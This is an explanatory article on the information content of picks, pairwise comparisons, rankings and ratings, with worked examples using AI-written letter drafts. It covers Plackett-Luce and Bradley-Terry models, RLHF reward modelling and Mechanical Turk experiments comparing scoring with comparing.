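# How much information a ranking, a rating or a pairwise comparison carries compared with a single pick

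## The most that each kind of answer can say

A person judging several options can pick the best, compare two, rank them all from best to worst, or rate each one on a fixed scale. Psychologists and market researchers collect such answers to learn what people prefer, committees use them to choose among job applicants or award nominees, and companies use them to train language models. The number of answers a judge could have given limits how much information each kind of answer can carry, and the answers of a judge who makes mistakes carry less than that limit. The units and formulas come from information theory, the mathematical study of messages and noise that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s.

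Suppose a tenant asks an AI system for a letter to her landlord about a broken heater and gets four drafts, A, B, C and D. She can pick the best, compare two, rank all four, or rate each from 1 to 5. A learner, which may be a researcher or a program, then tries to infer from her answer alone what she thinks of the drafts.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Before the tenant answers, the learner can only guess which draft she likes best, and her answer rules out some of the possibilities. *A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* describes each halving of the remaining probability as one bit of information. If the four drafts are equally likely to be her favourite, learning that it is A or B rules out half of the probability and gives one bit. Learning that it is A then gives a second bit, so identifying one draft among four takes two bits. In general, learning an outcome that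 had probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits, so less likely outcomes carry more information.

Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that the answer could turn out to be:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

Suppose the learner knows the tenant's earlier choices and expects her to pick A with probability 1/2, B with 1/4, and C and D with 1/8 each. A pick of A would then give the learner 1 bit and a pick of D would give 3, and the expected amount is 1.75 bits. If all four picks were equally likely, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. In general, an answer that can take m forms has an entropy of at most log₂ m bits, which is the ceiling of its format, and it reaches that ceiling only if the learner considers all m forms equally likely beforehand.

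A high entropy does not make an answer useful. A tenant who threw a four-sided die and wrote down the result would produce answers with the full two bits of entropy, and the learner would know nothing more about the drafts. Mutual information measures what the learner does gain:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the thing to be learned, Y is the answer, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the answer. For the die, the result is zero. A theorem in *Information measures*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, bounds mutual information by the smaller of the two entropies, H(X) and H(Y). An answer can therefore convey no more than its own entropy, and no more than there was to learn. If the learner only wants to know whether A beats B, a full ranking of the four drafts conveys one bit about that, the same as a single comparison.

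### Counting the possible answers

A pick from k options has k possible answers, so it can carry at most log₂ k bits, or 2 bits for the four drafts. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry at most 1 bit, however much the tenant had to read to make it.

A ranking amounts to a series of picks. The tenant picks the best of four drafts (up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits), then the best of the remaining three (up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits), then the better of the last two (1 bit), and the last place falls to whichever draft is left over. The sum is 4.58 bits. Counting the orders directly leads to the same figure, because 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 and log₂ 24 = 4.58. For k options the ceiling is

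log₂ k + log₂(k − 1) + … + log₂ 2 = log₂(k!)

One rating on a scale with L levels can take L values, so k ratings allow L to the power k combinations and carry at most k log₂ L bits. Four ratings from 1 to 5 allow 625 combinations, or at most 9.3 bits. The table gives the maximum number of bits for several set sizes (own calculations from these formulas), and its last column gives the number of pairs that a ranking determines.

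| Options (k) | Pick | Ranking | k ratings from 1 to 5 | Pairs, k(k − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 6 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 21 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 36 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 120 |

The most information a pick can convey grows slowly with the number of drafts. Going from two drafts to sixteen gives the tenant eight times as much to read and raises the maximum for her pick from one bit to four. The maximum for a ranking grows faster than in proportion to the number of drafts, because each further draft can go in more places than the last. Ratings from 1 to 5 have the highest maximum in small sets, but each further draft adds the same 2.3 bits. With twelve or more drafts, some of which must share a rating, a ranking can convey more.

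These figures assume that every order is possible, but a learner can often rule some out. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied objects whose positions in a space of d dimensions the learner knows, with a judge who prefers whichever object is closest to some ideal point. If the drafts differ only in length and the tenant has an ideal length in mind, their recursion for the number of possible orders gives 7 instead of 24, so a ranking can convey at most log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits. If length and politeness both count, 18 orders are possible, and with three such features all 24 are (own calculations). For n objects, the number of orders grows roughly like n to the power 2d, compared with n! without the assumption. Whatever the learner already knows about the tenant's taste must therefore be subtracted from the ceiling in the table.

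### Why six pairs do not make six bits

A ranking of four drafts carries at most 4.58 bits, although it settles six pairs and the answer for each pair alone can carry up to one bit. The total is less than six bits because the six answers depend on one another. Six independent yes-or-no answers could form 64 patterns, but only 24 of those fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking allows.

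Suppose that the tenant has put A over B and C over D. Each answer gave a full bit, and six of the 24 possible orders remain. The learner now asks her to compare B and C. Only one of the six orders, A, B, C, D, has B ahead of C. If she answers "B", which has probability 1/6, the learner gains 2.58 bits and knows the whole ranking, so the remaining three questions (A or C, A or D, B or D) would add no information. If she answers "C", which has probability 5/6, the learner gains 0.26 bits. The question gives 0.65 bits on average (own calculation), less than a full bit because the first two answers had already made one outcome more likely. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses the same three comparisons to make a related point about judges who err: the third answer raises the estimate of A against D, although it compared neither draft.

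A ranking of four drafts carries at most 0.76 bits per pair, averaged over its six pairs. The maximum falls to 0.51 bits per pair for nine drafts and 0.37 for sixteen. A dataset that lists all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine drafts therefore holds at most 18.5 bits.

The overlap helps a learner who chooses the questions. To rank four drafts, one question orders A and B, at most two more place C, and at most two more place D. Five comparisons therefore always suffice, and five is the smallest whole number above log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58. Jamieson and Nowak note that sorting a long list takes about n log₂ n comparisons, while the number of pairs is close to n²/2. In their setting, where the items have known positions in d dimensions, a learner who bases each question on earlier answers needs a number proportional to d log n on average, while one who draws pairs at random must ask about almost all of them.

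### What errors take away

Up to here the tenant has answered exactly as she would on reflection. People also misread, tire and change their minds, and label noise is the share of recorded judgements that differ from what the judge would hold on reflection. For a yes-or-no answer, information theory has a standard model of such errors, the binary symmetric channel. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, illustrates it with a noisy disk drive that transmits each bit correctly with probability 1 − f and flips it with probability f. Here the bit is the tenant's settled opinion on whether A or B is better, and a flip is a wrong answer. If she errs with probability p, one comparison conveys

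1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The function h is the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If one answer in twenty is wrong, 0.71 bits remain. This falls to 0.53 bits at one in ten, 0.28 at one in five, 0.12 at three in ten and zero at one in two. An error rate of ten per cent removes almost half the information because the learner does not know which answers are wrong. Identifying the wrong answers in a hundred comparisons at that rate would take about 47 bits.

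The formula rests on three assumptions that real comparisons often break. The first is that both drafts are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. If A comes from a far stronger system and the learner already expects it to win nine times in ten, even an error-free comparison conveys only 0.47 bits, and one with ten per cent errors conveys 0.21 (own calculations). The second is that the error rate is the same whichever draft is better. The third is that the learner has no hint as to which answers are doubtful. Suppose a tenant never errs on four pairs out of five and tosses a coin on the fifth, where the drafts are almost the same. Her error rate is also ten per cent, but if the learner can recognise the near-identical pairs, her comparisons convey 0.8 bits on average. An average error rate can therefore understate how much information a set of comparisons carries.

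Several people's answers to the same question convey less together than the sum of what each conveys alone. Three people who each err independently ten per cent of the time together convey 0.86 bits about whether A or B is better (own calculation). This is well short of three times the 0.53 bits that one of them conveys, because there is only one bit to find out.

Errors also reduce the information in picks and rankings. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the general rule that the information equals the maximum minus the entropy of the error, provided that the truth is uniformly distributed and the error does not depend on it. If the tenant's pick among four drafts misses her real favourite one time in ten, and lands on each of the other three equally often, it conveys 1.37 bits instead of 2. If she ranks the four drafts correctly seven times in ten and otherwise swaps one neighbouring pair, each of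 the three equally often, her ranking conveys 3.2 bits instead of 4.6 (own calculations). Even with mistakes in three rankings out of ten, the ranking conveys more than an error-free pick could, because a swap of neighbours leaves five of the six pairs intact.

For ratings the usual model has no right and wrong answers, only scatter. It treats a rating as the draft's quality plus noise, both of them normally distributed (on a bell curve) and independent of each other. Reliability, r, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in quality, so that r = 1 means no noise and r = 0 means nothing else. From the formula for two normal variables in the same lecture notes, where r is the square of their correlation, the rating conveys

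−½ log₂(1 − r) bits

about the draft's quality. A reliability of 0.5 yields half a bit, and only above 0.75 does a single rating convey more than one bit. Every further bit requires the noise share, 1 − r, to shrink to a quarter. Two bits take a reliability of 0.94, and the formula reaches 2.3 bits, the ceiling of a five-level scale, at 0.96. Averaging is the practical way up. Three independent ratings of the same draft, each with reliability 0.5, have an average with reliability 0.75, which conveys one bit (own calculations).

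This formula assumes that the noise is equally large for good and bad drafts, that the learner knows the mean and spread of the ratings, and that the scale is continuous. These assumptions are again easy to break. On a scale from 1 to 5, the tenant has to round her ratings, which can only lose information. A person who gives only fours and fives conveys at most one bit per draft, however consistent she is.

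The figures of 0.53 bits for a comparison and one bit for a rating also don't show that a rating is twice as good, because the two formulas measure knowledge of different things. The comparison formula concerns a question with two answers, which one bit fully answers, while the rating formula concerns a quantity that could have any value, which no finite number of bits can determine exactly.

### Level and order

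Ratings also convey how good the drafts are as a group, which a ranking leaves out. If the tenant ranks four letters to her landlord and then four recipes for lentil soup, the rankings give the learner the order within each set but don't show whether she liked the worst letter more than the best recipe. With ratings, the learner can compare a letter rated 4 with a recipe rated 2. Rankings alone can't show which requests an AI system handles badly, since four poor drafts and four excellent ones can produce the same ranking.

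If only the order matters, information about the level is of no use. Suppose that the quality of the drafts spreads evenly over the five levels and the tenant rates without error. Her four ratings then hold 9.3 bits, but only 3.4 of these concern the order of the drafts, against 4.6 for an error-free ranking (own calculation). The ratings fall short because of ties. All four differ in only 19 per cent of cases, and two or more drafts share the top score in 36 per cent. Goldberger and Rudi met the same problem when designing a method to find the best few items in a large pool with a limited budget of thumbs-up ratings and pairwise comparisons. Learning the average quality of the pool reduces the uncertainty about every item but doesn't show which items are best. A method that rewards any drop in uncertainty would therefore favour ratings unfairly, a mistake they say they made at first. Their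 own method collects ratings early, when a rough sorting is enough, and turns to comparisons once the contenders are close together.

Using ratings across requests also assumes that a 4 means the same thing each time. Goldberger and Rudi point out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators, while the meaning of a comparison is unambiguous. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses this problem theoretically. Each rater has thresholds of quality at which her score moves from one level to the next, and the learner does not know them. Even if all raters agree on the true order, the learner has to question every new rater to locate her thresholds before her scores help with the order. A number of ratings proportional to n log n is enough to put each of n items within a constant distance of its true rank, but closing the remaining gap takes many more. Comparisons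 need significantly fewer answers to produce a fine-grained order. The paper notes that earlier theoretical results in favour of scores assumed continuous scales.

A person's use of a rating scale can also change between settings. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes an experiment in which annotators rated responses to prompts for a language model from 1 to 7, once singly and once with two responses side by side. The two sets of ratings implied inconsistent orders in 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. Annotators may attend to different qualities when they see one response than when they see two, though this is a conjecture. Whatever the cause, the inconsistency is a reason not to treat ratings from different settings as points on one scale.

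### Bits learned and bits of selection

The information a learner gets from a ranking is easily confused with the amount of selection that goes into the final text. The tenant's ranking of four drafts can convey up to 4.6 bits. If she sends the best draft to her landlord and deletes the others, she has chosen one draft out of four, which is 2 bits of selection. The other 2.6 bits concern the order of the three deleted drafts and don't affect the letter the landlord reads. To put 4.6 bits of selection into the letter, the AI system would have to write 24 drafts and the tenant would have to find the best one.

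For a single pick from four drafts, the information learned and the selection among the drafts are both 2 bits. The gap between them is larger for ratings than for a ranking, since ratings can give up to 9.3 bits of information but only 2 bits of selection. Errors reduce selection as well as information. A draft drawn at random is also one out of four, but the draw does nothing to improve its quality. If the tenant misses her favourite one time in ten, her pick provides 1.37 bits of selection.

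Which count matters depends on how the answer will be used. Someone who needs one good letter today needs only the top pick, but the order of the rest is useful to a learner who wants to predict how the tenant will react to letters not yet written. The difference between the drafts ranked third and fourth might be a threat of legal action in the opening line, which could appear again in later drafts.

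### From a judge's answers to a trained model

To learn from many such answers, a learner needs a model that links them to something hidden behind them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a positive strength θ and sets the chance that option i beats option j at

P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that the judge picks i over j depends only on the difference sᵢ − sⱼ, where the score s is the logarithm of an option's strength θ. The Plackett-Luce model extends this to larger sets. The chance that the judge picks i from a set is θᵢ divided by the sum of all strengths in the set, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when the set has two options. A ranking is then a series of picks, each from the options still left, and its probability is the product of the chances of those picks. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) describes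 the model in detail.

If drafts A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, the tenant picks A half of the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each, the same probabilities as in the entropy example above. The ranking A, B, C, D has probability 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. She prefers A to B two times in three and A to C four times in five. Her error rate therefore depends on the gap in strength between the two drafts, whereas the simple formula used a single rate for every pair. One comparison at odds of two to one conveys only 0.08 bits about which draft is stronger, and one at four to one conveys 0.28 (own calculations, for a learner who knows the size of the gap but not its direction).

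Plackett-Luce makes a strong assumption, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever other drafts are offered. This assumption lets a learner break a ranking into pairs and estimate the strengths from those, a step that Saha and Gopalan call rank-breaking. People's choices may not satisfy the assumption. If C were a near copy of A, it would probably take most of its picks from A, which would lower A's odds against B.

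Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts these models to work. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its outputs and train a reward model, a second program that gives each output a score. Finally they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error: it writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Today this is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, give the formulas. Training chooses the reward model's scores h so as to maximise, over all recorded comparisons,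 the sum of

log σ( h(x, winner) − h(x, loser) )

where x is the request and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference in scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, and where developers collect rankings, they commonly enter every pair from each ranking. In the third step the language model maximises its average score minus a penalty that grows as its outputs drift from those of the starting model. The penalty guards against outputs that suit the quirks of the reward model more than the people behind it.

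The first of these formulas depends only on differences between scores within a request, so comparisons within requests do not determine how scores for different requests relate. Adding ten points to every score for letters to landlords, while leaving the scores for soup recipes alone, changes neither those differences nor the training objective. Any relation between the trained model's scores for different requests comes from elsewhere, for instance from similarities between the requests.

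Every step from the judge to the language model can lose information, and none can add to what the answers hold about her opinions. This is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Xie, in lecture slides for a course at Duke University, summarises the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Here X is the tenant's opinions, Y is her recorded answers and Z is the reward model that learned from them. The language model may know a lot about good letters from its earlier training, but what it gains from her answers cannot exceed what they conveyed. Summarising answers can also lose information. If developers replace the votes of three people who each err ten per cent of the time with the majority verdict, the information drops from 0.86 bits to 0.82, because the verdict doesn't show whether the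 vote was unanimous (own calculation). Similarly, a judge who privately scored two drafts and reported only which scored higher would convey no more than the scores themselves. Real comparisons may convey more, however, because people may judge differently when they compare drafts directly.

Developers routinely discard some of this information. Comparison forms often ask how much better one output is than the other. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows an eight-point scale from an early project at the AI company Anthropic. An answer on that scale can carry at most three bits, but Lambert notes that its makers reduced the answer to a binary signal, which can carry at most one, before they trained the reward model. This discards up to two bits per answer.

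The waste may be smaller than it looks. *When Less Is More* (2025) analyses a model in which judges give graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" or "much better", and the strength of an answer follows the same distribution whichever draft wins and however wide the gap between the drafts. With enough answers, a learner who adds up the grades reaches the wrong verdict on a pair more often than one who only counts wins, because the strengths add noise and no information about the drafts. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which concerns what a learner could extract with the best possible method. A learner who knew the strengths were uninformative would ignore them and lose nothing. The calculation changes if real judges' grades do follow the gap between drafts, which is an empirical question.

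## Finding the best item: picks from larger sets against rankings

Suppose the AI system has written a hundred drafts of the letter and the tenant can only judge a few at a time. The system shows her a set of drafts, uses her answer to choose the next set, and continues until it can name a draft that is the best or close to it. It could show her two drafts at a time or ten, and ask for the best one or for the best few in order. Saha and Gopalan worked out how the number of questions needed depends on these choices when her answers follow the Plackett-Luce model.

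In their problem, the learner looks for an item close to the best of n items by showing the judge k of them per question. The judge reveals the top m in order, so m = 1 is a pick and m = k is a full ranking. An item qualifies as close to the best if it would beat the true best in a direct comparison with probability above 1/2 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.1, a draft qualifies if the tenant would prefer it to the best one more than 40 per cent of the time. δ is the highest allowed probability that the learner names an item that does not qualify.

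When the judge only picks a winner, the number of questions is of order

(n/ε²) ln(1/δ)

and k does not appear. Twice as many items take twice as many questions, and half the tolerance takes four times as many, but the order is the same for picks from ten as for pairwise comparisons. When the judge reveals the top m in order, the lower bound falls to

(n/(mε²)) ln(1/δ)

and algorithms in the same paper come within a logarithmic factor of it. The pattern also holds for a learner who wants all n items in order, as Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, showed. There the number of questions is of order (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) for picks from sets of any size, and top-m rankings again divide it by m.

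These results describe how the number of questions grows, but they leave the actual number very uncertain. For a hundred drafts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof guarantee only that some sets of drafts require about 80 questions. The simplest of the paper's algorithms, Trace-the-Best, would need about 330,000 pairwise comparisons or 180,000 picks from sets of ten (own calculations). The theorem therefore allows a moderate gain from larger sets but rules out a gain that keeps growing with k on every problem.

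Larger sets could even require more picks. If the learner may vary the size of its sets up to k, an algorithm called Halving-Battle reaches the order given above. If every set must have exactly k items, the bound for the paper's best algorithm has ln(k/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Saha and Gopalan conjecture that this increase is unavoidable unless δ is much smaller than 1/k. At δ = 0.05, going from pairs to sets of ten would then raise the logarithm by 44 per cent.

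### Why competition cancels the gain

Trace-the-Best shows why larger sets reduce the number of picks needed by at most about half. The algorithm keeps a running champion and shows it repeatedly in a set with k − 1 newcomers. To decide whether a newcomer is better than the champion, it counts only the rounds that one of the two won, which the independence of irrelevant alternatives allows. If ten drafts are about equally good, any two of them together win only one round in five. The algorithm therefore repeats each set 2k/ε² × ln(2n/δ) times, a number proportional to k. Each set eliminates k − 1 items, so there are about n/(k − 1) sets. The total number of rounds therefore depends on k only through the factor k/(k − 1), which is 2 for pairs and 1.1 for sets of ten.

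A larger set tests more items at once, but a good item has more rivals in it and is picked less often in any one round. If the judge names the top m items, more rounds give information about any given pair, so the algorithm can cut the repetitions by a factor of m.

The lower bound shows that a better learner could not avoid this. Suppose draft 1 beats every other draft with probability 1/2 + ε and the others are equally good. For each other draft a, consider an alternative world in which a beats draft 1 by the same margin. A learner who is right with probability 1 − δ in all these worlds must collect enough evidence to tell the actual world from each alternative. The proof measures this evidence by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer is in the actual world than in the alternative, averaged over the answers that the actual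 world produces. Telling the two worlds apart takes a total of at least ln(1/(2.4δ)), or about 2.1 for δ = 0.05.

One pick from a set that contains draft a supplies at most (1/k)(R − 1/R)² of this evidence, where R = (1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) is the odds at which draft 1 beats the others. The factor 1/k reflects how seldom draft a wins. Each question bears on up to k alternatives, one for each draft in the set, so the k and the 1/k cancel, and the evidence summed over all alternatives is at most 256ε² per question for any k, provided ε is at most about 0.35. The learner must rule out n − 1 alternatives, so it needs at least (n − 1) ln(1/(2.4δ)) / (256ε²) questions.

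For rankings, the proof also uses the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the evidence from a sequence equals the evidence from its first element, plus that from the second given the first, and so on. The second place in a ranking is a pick from the remaining k − 1 drafts. It supplies up to 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k, but only if draft a is still among them, which has probability about (k − 1)/k. Multiplying the two gives 1/k again. Each further place adds up to the same amount, so m places supply up to m times the evidence of one. The last place in a full ranking adds nothing, because only one draft is left.

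### What a pick shows about quality

Saha and Gopalan also explain this informally in bits, saying that a pick from k items carries on the order of ln k bits, which they consider not much more than a comparison carries. This accounts for slow growth but not for the absence of growth, since a pick from sixteen items can carry up to four bits and a comparison at most one. Fisher information is a better guide. It measures how strongly the probabilities of the answers respond to a small change in an item's score. For the score s of one item, it is the probability-weighted average, over the possible answers, of the squared derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to s. An answer contributes nothing if it is just as likely when a draft is slightly better as when it is slightly worse. With N independent answers and one unknown score, an unbiased estimate of that score cannot have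 a variance below 1/(N × Fisher information).

In the Plackett-Luce model, if the judge picks an item with probability p, a pick carries Fisher information p(1 − p) about that item's score. When all k items are equally good, p = 1/k for each, and the total over the k items is

1 − 1/k for a pick.

A ranking is a series of picks, so its total is the sum of (1 − 1/k), (1 − 1/(k − 1)) and so on down to (1 − 1/2), which equals

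k − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) for a ranking.

The table lists these totals (own calculations) beside the ceilings. Bits and Fisher information are different units, so the useful comparisons are between columns in the same unit and between how the columns grow with k.

| Options (k) | Pick: ceiling in bits | Pick: Fisher information | Ranking: ceiling in bits | Ranking: Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
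| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.89 | 18.5 | 6.17 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 0.94 | 44.3 | 12.62 |

The total evidence from a pick never reaches 1, so a pick from a larger set always gives less than twice the evidence of a pairwise comparison. This limit matches the factor k/(k − 1) in Trace-the-Best, which falls from 2 towards 1 as the sets grow. Larger sets also spread a pick's evidence over more drafts. A pick supplies 0.25 per draft read in a pair but only 0.10 in a set of nine, whereas a ranking of nine supplies 0.69 per draft. Ranking only the top three of nine supplies 2.62 in total, almost three times as much as picking the winner alone, as expected from the theorem.

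As the set grows, the maximum number of bits a pick can carry keeps rising, but its Fisher information levels off. The maximum depends on the number of possible answers, while Fisher information measures how much the answer depends on quality. If sixteen drafts are equally good, the tenant's pick has four bits of entropy, but almost all of that is chance.

When drafts are nearly equal, a ranking still gains much more information from a larger set than a pick does. Suppose the drafts' scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that the tenant prefers the better of two typical drafts at odds of about three to two. Her pick then conveys about 0.03 bits about the scores when she sees two drafts, 0.05 when she sees four and 0.06 when she sees sixteen. A ranking of four conveys 0.12 bits and a ranking of nine about 0.4 (own calculations, using an approximation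 for small differences). All of these figures are far below the ceilings.

### When the drafts differ widely

The theorem about picks concerns the worst case, in which many items are almost as good as the best. At the other extreme, suppose that each draft is ten times as strong as the next and the learner doesn't know their order. A pairwise comparison then conveys 0.56 bits about the order of the two drafts. A pick conveys 1.48 bits about the order of four drafts and 3.48 bits about the order of sixteen (own calculations). Errors reduce the information in a pick by about half a bit however large the set, so the share it conveys of its maximum, log₂ k bits for k drafts, approaches 100% as the set grows. If each draft is a hundred times as strong as the next, the loss is less than a tenth of a bit.

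With a judge who never errs, picking from larger sets reduces the number of questions by even more than the ceilings suggest. Finding the best of a hundred drafts takes 99 pairwise comparisons but only 11 picks from ten, because each pick eliminates nine drafts. Ranking the ten drafts each time would save no further questions, since a draft that has lost once cannot be the best. The m-fold advantage of rankings in this task therefore depends on the judge making errors, because the lower places are useful only when the learner cannot fully trust the first.

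*From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) formalizes the gain from larger sets in easy cases. It gives an algorithm that works from picks and needs a number of questions proportional to Θ/k, ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of the gaps between items. Here Θ is the sum of the k largest strengths, on a scale where the best item has strength 1. If all other items have strength 0.01, going from pairs to sets of ten lowers Θ/k from 0.51 to 0.11. If they have strength 0.99, Θ/k stays at about 0.99 (own calculations). Top-m rankings reduce the number of questions further in this analysis too.

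Which case is closer to practice depends on where the options come from. Drafts that one system writes for one request are likely to be more alike than drafts from systems of very different ability, so picks from larger sets would gain less when one system writes all the drafts.

### How reliable are the lower places?

The advantage of rankings depends on the assumption that the judge orders the lower places as carefully as she chooses the winner. Economists and market researchers have tested this assumption on surveys in which people rank products or policies. They call the Plackett-Luce model the rank-ordered logit or the exploded logit. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, economics and market research developed the model independently.

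A respondent who ranks several options supplies several picks, as in the calculation above. In 1982 the marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin published a procedure that uses the extra picks to estimate the model's coefficients, which describe how much each feature of an option matters to people. If the model holds, the coefficients should be the same whether the researcher uses only the top choices or the whole ranking. In practice they often change significantly with the number of places used, and several studies found that people rank their less preferred options less reliably than their favourites. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) developed tests of the model and a weighted estimator for data in which the noise differs between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked choices.

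If the tenant becomes careless after her first choice and distinguishes differences in score only half as sharply, each later pick supplies a quarter of the information it otherwise would, because Fisher information grows with the square of this sharpness. A ranking of four then carries 1.04 instead of 1.92, and a ranking of nine carries 2.21 instead of 6.17 (own rough calculations). Both still carry more than a single pick. Having the lower places does no harm to a learner who knows how careless the tenant is, but a learner who gives every place full weight would underestimate the differences between the drafts.

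Yan and Yoo argue in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that coefficients can also be unstable when people rank coherently but the model assumes the wrong kind of randomness, so instability doesn't prove carelessness. In the Plackett-Luce model, the judge's impression of each option is its score plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. Suppose the tenant's errors are normally distributed instead, and she sorts four nearly equal drafts by her impressions, with equal care throughout. A researcher who fits the Plackett-Luce model separately to her three successive choices would conclude that her sharpness fell to 70 per cent of its initial level at the second choice and to 53 per cent at the third (own calculation). Yan and Yoo conclude that estimation methods that don't depend on the exact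 form of the randomness could solve this problem. Asking the same people to rank the same options again would be a more direct check, because it would show how often each place changes, without the need to assume a model.

### Whole rankings or separate pairs

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways to train a reward model on rankings. In its setting, an output's true score is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner estimates the weights from n requests, each with K ranked outputs. The first method chooses the weights that make the observed rankings most probable under the Plackett-Luce model. The second splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as separate Bradley-Terry comparisons, as OpenAI did for its language model InstructGPT.

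Both methods converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks in proportion to

√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

where 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds. The bound for whole rankings contains an additional factor of K², which seems to favour splitting, but Zhu and colleagues attribute it to a loose analysis. As the number of rankings grows, the method that uses whole rankings has the smaller variance. Their simulations used three randomly drawn features and between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both errors shrank with more data, the whole-ranking method did better, and its lead was larger for nine items than for four.

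The loss from splitting is modest when the outputs are nearly equal and each has its own unknown score. Splitting needs about 6 per cent more rankings of four outputs, or 14 per cent more rankings of nine, to reach the same accuracy, and never more than a third more (own calculations). Recording only the winner loses much more, since a pick from nine carries about a seventh of the Fisher information of a ranking.

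Splitting a ranking into pairs is riskier when judging how accurate the estimated scores are. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine would carry a total Fisher information of 18 if they were independent, but the ranking carries only 6.17. Treating the pairs as independent makes the standard errors too small, by a factor of 1.8 for rankings of nine and 1.3 for rankings of four (own calculations). The scores are still sound, but some differences between outputs will appear established when they could be due to chance.

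Estimates that are accurate on average also don't guarantee a good choice of output. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible outputs in which a learner who always chooses the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it collects. This can happen when the data cover some outputs poorly, because the estimate for one of them may be far too high. Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract from each estimate a margin that grows with its uncertainty. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Rankings have the same problem, since a pairwise comparison is a ranking of two, and more information about the outputs a judge has seen does not make up for those she has rarely or never seen. In RLHF, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model has a similar effect to pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues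 regard their analysis as a theoretical reason for using the penalty.

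## Comparing against scoring: seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk

A score seems to carry more information than a comparison. On a scale from 0 to 100, the tenant can choose among 101 values, which allows up to 6.7 bits per draft, while a comparison allows one. Sorting the drafts by her scores also gives every pairwise comparison. By the data-processing inequality, a learner who sees only that order cannot know more about the drafts than one who sees the scores. These arguments seem to favor collecting scores over comparisons whenever scores are available.

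Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people earn small sums for short tasks. They designed seven tasks and recruited 100 people for each, and chance decided whether a person got the scoring or the comparing version. Scorers typed a number for each item:

- the fraction of a box that a circle filled (25 circles)
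- the age of a person in a photograph (10 photographs)
- the distance between two American cities (16 pairs of cities)
- the number of misspelled words in a paragraph (8 paragraphs)
- the frequency of a piano note (10 audio clips)
- the quality of an advertising tagline (10 taglines)
- the relevance of an image to the search query "Internet" (20 images)

Comparers saw the same items in pairs and chose from each pair the one they thought had the larger number. Everyone received 20 cents. Only people with at least 100 approved jobs and a 95 per cent approval rate could take part.

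To measure errors the same way in both versions, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons. They took each scorer's answers to consecutive questions and checked whether the larger number belonged to the larger item, counting a tie as half an error. The table shows the resulting error rates and the median time for a whole task. A 2015 follow-up by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, reports the same seven experiments with some different figures, shown in brackets.

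| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 6% | 18% (17%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 46% (20%) | 84 s | 305 s (144 s) |
| Spelling | 40% | 46% (42%) | 144 s (316 s) | 525 s |
| Sounds | 20% | 31% (29%) | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% (44%) | 31% (42%) | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance | 22% (31%) | 27% (35%) | 105 s | 185 s |

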